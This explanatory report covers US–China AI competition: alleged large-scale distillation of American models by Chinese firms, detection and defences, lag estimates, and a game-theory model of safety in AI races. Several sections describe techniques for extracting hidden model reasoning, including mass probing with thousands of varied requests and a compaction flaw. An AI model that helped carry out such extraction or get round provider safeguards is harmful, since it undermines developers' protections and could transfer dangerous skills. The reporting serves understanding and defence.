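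AI companies could lose a lot of talent by turning away foreign researchers. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals. Researchers who were turned away might join Chinese developers instead. In an earlier case, the US government accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and in 1955 allowed him to leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. US law also restricts hiring based on national origin or citizenship, with exceptions for some jobs, such as those where a government contract requires citizens.

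The case against a general ban therefore seems stronger, but there is still a case for extra care with the most sensitive secrets. A company could check everyone with access to its most valuable insights, whatever their nationality, for suspicious behaviour like Ding's. He uploaded confidential files in bulk, hid his roles at two other companies and allegedly had someone else use his badge. The company could also ask the government to clear the few people who work in the top compartments, and continue to hire widely for everything else.

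## How much can be copied through a model's own answers?

A company can vet its staff, but it has to let strangers question its released models because it sells their answers. A rival can train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. The rival never sees the original's weights or training methods, but its model can acquire some of the original's abilities.

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies and officials object to competitors secretly distilling American models on a large scale, and call it "illicit", "malicious" or "adversarial" distillation.

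### How distillation works

The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that distillation can contribute to both pre-training and post-training. In post-training, the copier starts with a student that already has broad knowledge from pre-training. To make the student better at programming, for example, the copier writes or collects thousands of programming tasks. Software sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws away bad ones, such as code that doesn't run.

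The student then learns to predict each saved answer one token at a time. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and the error it reduces is called the loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(next token in the teacher's answer | the prompt and the answer so far)

P is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. A token assigned 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 90% adds only 0.1. After training on millions of answers, the student tends to write as the teacher would, including on similar tasks it hasn't seen.

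The teacher can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. Finally, the copier tests the student on new tasks and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

Copiers especially want the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes while working out an answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out. The leading American developers therefore hide most of this reasoning from customers.

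### How it differs from stealing weights

Stealing weights is a crime and takes a break-in or an insider, whereas a distiller can open an account. Training a competing model on the answers breaks the provider's terms of service, but it is less clear whether it is illegal. The methods used to get access may well be illegal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the services reselling Claude in China use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model.

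Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, copies an approximation of the skills that the queries covered. The distiller has to supply its own base model and needs continued access to the original model, which the provider can cut off. A thief who steals the weights doesn't need that access and gets the whole model, including abilities the thief hasn't thought to test.

A developer can protect a model from distillation by not offering it to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which the public can use. A distiller that has to wait for a public release also starts late. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model about three months before the public did, so a distiller that needed another three months to collect answers and train on them would be about six months behind Anthropic's staff.

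### The advisory of September 2026

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew.

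The table summarises the accusations. The details for Z.ai come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | American models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing and legal work for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Eighteen or more, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models |
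| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

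The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and cite its scale and sophistication as evidence. But they give their attributions without the account records or intelligence that outsiders would need to check them.

Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That was also months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or combined several campaigns. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without OpenAI's help.

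The agencies also say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public only since 9 June, and by July people were arguing about whether K3 was a copy. Moonshot therefore had at most about seven weeks to use Fable's answers. That is probably long enough to improve a model in post-training, but K3's broad knowledge must have come mostly from elsewhere.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Public replies to the advisory from the other five companies or from Beijing are hard to find.

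### What the developers have reported

According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies under investigation. Anthropic has published the most detailed counts since then. In February 2026, it reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in September it reported much larger campaigns.

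| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
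| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |

Anthropic's September report also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It does not list StepFun among the copiers, and the agencies do not name SenseTime or Xiaomi.

Anthropic gives more information than the agencies about how it identified the companies. In February it said it had matched internet addresses and account data, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Outsiders still can't examine the records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips.

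The counts also include different kinds of use. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is true, someone who tested one of these models through an affected service may have unknowingly measured Claude's abilities.

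OpenAI has focused on attempts to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July 2026, it saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users. The company attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. It did not say how many requests succeeded.

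A company that copies a rival's model through its answers may also reveal to the rival what it is working on. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's relayed traffic contained the specifications and strategic objectives of another Chinese technology company's main AI programme.

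### How much training data does this provide?

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are the largest reported haul. Suppose Claude's side of each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and that Alibaba saved everything:

151 million × 2,000 ≈ 300 billion tokens

For comparison, consider a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP on a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, the run processes:

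10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

The text Alibaba collected would be about 1.8% of that. The share would be about 0.5% if exchanges averaged 500 tokens, and about 9% if they averaged 10,000, which is possible for long programming tasks. It therefore could not replace pre-training, even if every answer were unique and usable.

However, post-training needs far less data. In February, Anthropic described copiers generating the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" needed for reinforcement learning, and there were thousands of times as many Alibaba exchanges. Training once on 300 billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the 100 MW data centre in the earlier example could do in about 18 hours.

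The answers are also cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $7.5 million, not counting the charge for the prompts. The American agencies say that DeepSeek also acquired data cheaply, and that the $5.6 million it reported for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But at the same price, 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000, or about 4% of $5.6 million. The agencies' objection is much stronger if "true cost" means what the American developers spent building the teacher models.

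### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation works best for skills that can be shown through many examples, such as solving problems step by step, writing code and using software tools. Anthropic says its research found large gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It says the research also found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has not published enough detail for others to check the size of these gains.

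The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, some of which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Someone could therefore train a student on harmless programming answers and use what it learned for cyberattacks that the teacher would have refused to help with.

OpenAI tested how much such a student gains from a teacher's hidden reasoning. It trained two versions of one pre-trained model on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer would see. After supervised fine-tuning, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better.

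The advantage mostly disappeared after further training by reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the version with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and lost to the other version with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this was compute for answering questions, not for training. OpenAI still thinks hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The reported comparison is between two distilled students, so it does not show how well the same model would have done without a teacher.

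Researchers from several institutions, including the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute, looked for signs of copying in finished models. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, they asked each model 90 questions and gave open-weight models the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K3's continuations were often strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the DeepSeek model they tested nor Inkling, an American open-weight model, resembled Claude in this way.

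The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Two developers might produce similar reasoning because they used similar data or methods. The negative result for DeepSeek is weak evidence that it didn't copy, because a developer can rewrite another model's reasoning before training on it. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude itself to clean up the reasoning it had collected.

### What distillation leaves out

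The developer of a student model still needs chips to pre-train it, run experiments and serve customers. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. Distillation doesn't increase China's share, but it can reduce the compute needed to develop a particular skill. Just Security also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach American performance with much less compute.

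The answers also don't give the copier the teacher's training system or its builders' experience. A developer that relied entirely on imitation would have trouble overtaking its teacher, and would have to collect new answers whenever a better model came out. MiniMax's sudden switch to Anthropic's new model is consistent with that kind of reliance. But reinforcement learning can take a student beyond the examples it copied, so a company might start by imitating and later do more of its own research.

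Access to a strong model can help with this research too. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure, build training environments and study model designs. Alibaba's engineers were using Claude to help with their work, which is different from distillation, where they would train Qwen to imitate it. Blocking the collection of training data would not necessarily stop this kind of help.

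The public evidence suggests that distillation makes post-training faster and cheaper, but it does not show that Chinese developers would fall far behind without it. A better test would be what happens to Chinese models if American companies succeed in shutting those developers out. If the next generation fell further behind in reasoning and programming but not in other areas, the agencies' claim about the "critical core" would look much stronger.

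### The case that the accusation is overstated

American companies also train on other people's work. Elon Musk admitted in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Anthropic accuses others of taking its answers, but authors accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. It settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion in September 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls distillation an important principle of open-source AI and warns that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

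Copying can also be hard to tell from ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that each common method of collecting reasoning can have a harmless purpose. A business may legitimately ask a model thousands of similar questions or use it to grade other models. If providers treat all such use as suspicious, they may shut out researchers and honest customers.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that distillation is a uniquely Chinese practice or the main cause of Chinese progress, but they are less convincing as a defence of the campaigns. Musk's admission doesn't explain why a company would need thousands of fake accounts, and many of the accused companies' requests came through services that hid users' locations. The claim that large-scale copying took place is therefore better supported than the agencies' claim about how much it contributed to Chinese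 progress.

### How developers defend their models

Providers can look for accounts that behave more like machines than people. The agencies' warning signs include use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly one per account every 100 seconds. The July requests to OpenAI averaged only about four per user over two days, so they were harder to spot by checking accounts individually.

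When an account looks suspicious, the provider can ask for proof of identity, block the account or share its details with other companies. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Banning accounts one by one has limited effect because resellers replace them. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with ordinary customers' requests.

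Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. They can summarise or encrypt the model's reasoning, vary its style or send suspected copiers to a weaker model. Experiments with smaller models suggest that changing the wording of the reasoning can make it much worse as training data while the original model stays about as accurate. The agencies recommend that companies do some of this without telling the user. A customer wrongly suspected of copying might then pay for worse answers without knowing it.

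In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. A copier can still try many methods and then repeat one that works. Anthropic saw one company test more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and use the successful ones in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 24 of 12,000 requests would work.

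According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint obtained hidden reasoning through a flaw in OpenAI's compaction feature, which shortens long conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw in October 2026.

Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after safeguards made the model's answers less useful. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the protections were weaker. A developer that strengthens the safeguards on only its newest model may therefore send copiers to its older models or to its competitors.

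## How well do the United States and China see each other's progress?

American analysts can often learn more about a released Chinese model than about an American one, because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. They know much less about those developers' current work and how many chips the developers have. Chinese analysts can't download the leading American models, but they can read a free press, court records and company accounts.

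### The American view of China

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI, the US testing centre, examined a Chinese model released that June. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests, alter the model or cut off access. CAISI published the results about three weeks after the model's release.

Open publication also makes training compute easier to estimate. Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and labels the estimate "confident". It rates its estimates for GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose developers have not published the weights, as "speculative", its least certain grade.

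Chips are harder to count. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, accuses Chinese developers of smuggling American chips and using data centres abroad to get round export controls. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot used chips it obtained directly as well as advanced chips in Thailand, which a count of chips in China would miss.

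In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than a tenth of what the 100 MW data centre in the earlier example could hold. Such cases prove that smuggling happens, but investigators can count only the shipments they discover.

Little is publicly known about what American spies learn. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese technology company. Recruiting informants is probably harder than hacking. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources from 2010 to 2012.

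AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Chinese AI companies are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. This is plausible, but the essay offers no data on how often either side succeeds. The September advisory on distillation shows that US agencies follow Chinese developers closely, though much of its information may have come from American companies' account records.

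### The Chinese view of the United States

A Chinese analyst can learn a lot about American AI from newspapers and stock-market filings, which have revealed the existence of unreleased models and the price of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX. American companies also publish long documents about their models' abilities and risks. According to Just Security, Chinese developers do not publish comparable safety evaluations.

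Official American tests are another source of information. CAISI published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, alongside those for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. A Chinese evaluator who could test only GPT-5.5 would have put the American lead at about 20 points, but CAISI's public report showed that it was about 36.

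News may also spread through personal ties. Chinese researchers at American companies can tell former classmates who is working on what without stealing any files. There is no public measure of how often Beijing uses its National Intelligence Law to press such employees for information, and there are too few known insider cases to estimate it.

In 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to the Chinese state had also broken into several American telephone companies, taken call records and intercepted the communications of some people in government and politics. Similar access to an AI company could reveal its plans even if its model weights stayed safe. There is little public evidence that China has read a frontier developer's internal messages, but most state intrusions never become public.

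The most direct way for either country to see the other's progress is to use its models. A company that sends Claude 151 million requests to collect training data also learns a great deal about what Claude can do, though not about a model that Anthropic keeps for its own staff.

### Was DeepSeek-R1 a failure to collect or a failure to read?

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before then, and that the news wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. AI Frontiers quotes an article in The Cipher Brief that said senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", as did many leading AI developers. The article said this suggested that the intelligence agencies had not done enough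 to warn them.

Yet much of the evidence was already public. DeepSeek had published the weights of a large coding model in June 2024. In November it released a public preview of R1 and claimed that it matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on difficult mathematics. On 26 December it released V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that included the now famous $5.6 million figure.

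V3 was also a strong model. It scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, while the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129. Epoch calculated these scores later, but anyone could have tested V3 in December. OpenAI had already shown in September that training a model to reason could greatly improve it. A careful reader could therefore have expected a good Chinese reasoning model soon, without knowing exactly when it would come or how good it would be.

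It would have taken spying to learn the finished R1's test results before its release, DeepSeek's total stock of chips, and whether it had copied American models. These facts bear on how DeepSeek made its progress and how much it spent. Published material already showed that DeepSeek was close to the frontier, so the surprise seems to have come mainly from not reading it. This judgement could change if the government released its files. An official who had ignored a classified warning would also have had a reason to claim to be surprised.

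AI Frontiers draws a different lesson, that states pay too much attention to chips and data centres and too little to better methods. V3 supports this, since Epoch estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute for GPT-4 in 2023. An analyst who ranked projects by compute would have ranked it low. Gul adds that the United States has three leading developers, while China has dozens that take turns near the frontier. American analysts therefore have many more companies to watch, and may next be surprised by one they have not yet noticed.

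Some of the alarm may also have been excessive. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people did use the Chinese models of summer 2026 for such work.

The former official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the US Commerce Department kept the results internal for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

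Officials did better with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026 and, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours. The American and British institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The assessment put K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes could run only some of their tests, so the comparison is less certain than the one for GLM-5.2.

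### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones compare release dates. If a Chinese model released in June performs as well as an American one released in February, the lag is four months. The result depends on which tests are used and on what counts as catching up.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

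Epoch uses a lenient test for open models. It resamples the benchmark scores repeatedly and counts an open model as having caught up if that model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must actually score higher, the average lag rises to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April and scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November), so by the stricter rule it was about five months behind. The margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the looser rule gives a shorter lag.

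Epoch compares open models with closed ones. This approximates a comparison of China with the United States because the strongest open models have recently been Chinese, but it leaves out Alibaba's closed models. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't release all their best models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a longer test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released seven months before it.

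The institute therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network test weaker evidence because it used few networks, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models. It also cautions that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

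CAISI reached a longer estimate in May 2026, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It fitted a statistical model in which each AI has an ability and each task a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI rates models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

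DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests and choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

An agency can still bias the results by choosing tests that suit its own country's models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

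Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate, from October 2026, that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. The table compares the estimates.

| Source and date | Models compared with the frontier | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models since 2023 | General | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
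| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend, but the estimates agree on a lag of months rather than years. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage can still mean a long delay. Epoch's 8-point gap, for example, was only about 5% of the top American score at the time.

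All these figures leave out internal use before release, which lasted about three months for Anthropic's first Mythos-class model. If a Chinese developer released an equally capable model four months after such a model came out, and had finished it one month before releasing it, the real gap would be six months.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projects that the lag may grow to as much as nine months as the United States tightens its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere in Asia and American developers get better at stopping distillation. This is a forecast, but it could help show how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips and distillation.

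### Why a short lag does not show how a rival caught up

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. The short interval made some people suspect copying. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but also that R1 did not fully catch up.

At least three explanations fit the dates. DeepSeek may have worked out the method itself, perhaps because it started before September or because o1 had shown that the idea worked. It may have trained on answers from OpenAI's models, as American agencies allege. Someone who knew OpenAI's method may have told DeepSeek about it, though there is no public evidence of such a leak.

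Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple model that helps explain the problem. A rival can get a capability by several routes, including its own research, theft, leaks and distillation, and the waiting time is that of whichever route succeeds first. If each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, the rates add up:

average wait = 1 ÷ (rate of own research + rate of copying + …)

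Suppose a developer's own research succeeds at a rate of twice a year and copying at a rate of once a year. The average wait for either to succeed is a third of a year, or four months. It would also be four months if the developer relied only on research, or only on copying, at a rate of three times a year. Commey uses the model to compare ways of releasing AI, not to explain R1, but it follows that the lag alone isn't enough to tell whether a developer did its own research, copied, or did both.

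A very short lag between rival releases would be informative, because research and training take time. DeepSeek previewed R1 only about ten weeks after o1-preview appeared, so it probably either had a head start or found the method easy to reproduce. But ten weeks is also long enough to collect answers from a rival's model.

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made it harder to copy. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples from another model. This shows that DeepSeek had a working method of its own, but its base model may still have learned from text written by OpenAI's models. Dated records of DeepSeek's experiments, or the account records behind the agencies' accusation, could largely settle how much DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's models.

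### Is China becoming harder to see?

China has put some limits on its AI researchers' travel. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These reports relied on unnamed sources and are more than a year and a half old, so they are weak evidence of today's rules.

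Travel limits mostly reduce what Americans can learn from conversation, such as what a company will try next or which experiments have failed. They do not stop a company from publishing its models' weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released K3's weights under its own licence. According to Just Security, companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. That may reduce its use in business, but outsiders can still download K3 and study it.

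Alibaba has gone further than DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in closing its models. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers. If the other three companies did the same, CAISI would have to test their models through accounts that the companies could monitor or close, and estimates of training compute would become much rougher.

Americans probably know more about released Chinese models now than they did when DeepSeek's R1 came out. Governments test the models sooner, and two Chinese developers are now listed companies that publish their accounts. But CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, so the American public may see less of what its government finds. Americans can probably also learn less from Chinese researchers in person than they once could.

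China's view of American technology has probably become less clear too. American companies publish less about how they train their models, hide more of the models' reasoning and restrict what their own staff can see. New safety laws and intense press coverage make some information public, but they reveal more about the models' abilities and risks than about the companies' methods.

### Does China see more than it shows?

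There is a good case that China sees more of the people and plans behind American AI than it reveals of its own. American researchers and executives speak more freely than Chinese ones, and China can read an open American press that has no Chinese equivalent. AI Frontiers also describes American AI companies' security as "shockingly lax" and suggests that China may find spying easier than the United States does. But nobody outside the two governments can compare what their spies have found.

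Chinese developers reveal more of their released technology than the leading American developers do, since anyone can download most of the best Chinese models. They also tend to exaggerate their progress rather than hide it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. AI Frontiers warns that China might pretend to be behind so that rivals don't interfere. A state project might do that, but companies have good reason to exaggerate because they need customers and investors.

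The US government may also be better able to judge the size of the gap. The leading models are American, so the size of the lead depends heavily on models that American companies have not released. CAISI can test some of these alongside the Chinese models it has downloaded. The Chinese government can demand information from its own companies, but it has to judge unreleased American models from leaks, published scores and whatever its spies can find. It could know many American secrets and still misjudge how far behind China is. The US government could make a similar mistake if a Chinese developer did not release its best model.

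## Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer or more dangerous?

The United States and China may each misjudge how far ahead or behind the other is. Better information could stop a country from taking risks to beat a rival it overestimates. But it could also reveal that the rival is close behind and give the country a reason to hurry. Researchers have used game theory to study which effect is stronger, and found that it depends on how much luck affects the race, how hostile the rivals are and whether each side can respond to what it sees.

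### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A less capable team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions.

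If the winner's safety is 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build such an AI. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

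| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but in the last row the race is safer when both teams know everything than when each knows only its own capability. They acknowledge this exception, which occurs when µ and enmity are both low. In every row, total ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result.

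When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team usually wins only if its rival is also weak. When teams also know each other's capability, two strong teams may take big risks too if they are close in capability. If µ is high, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so full information is more dangerous.

### How much safety a lead can buy

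Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one has a lead of d. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety below s − d. The follower's expected payoff from winning would then be just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower will therefore try to overtake if:

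s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e

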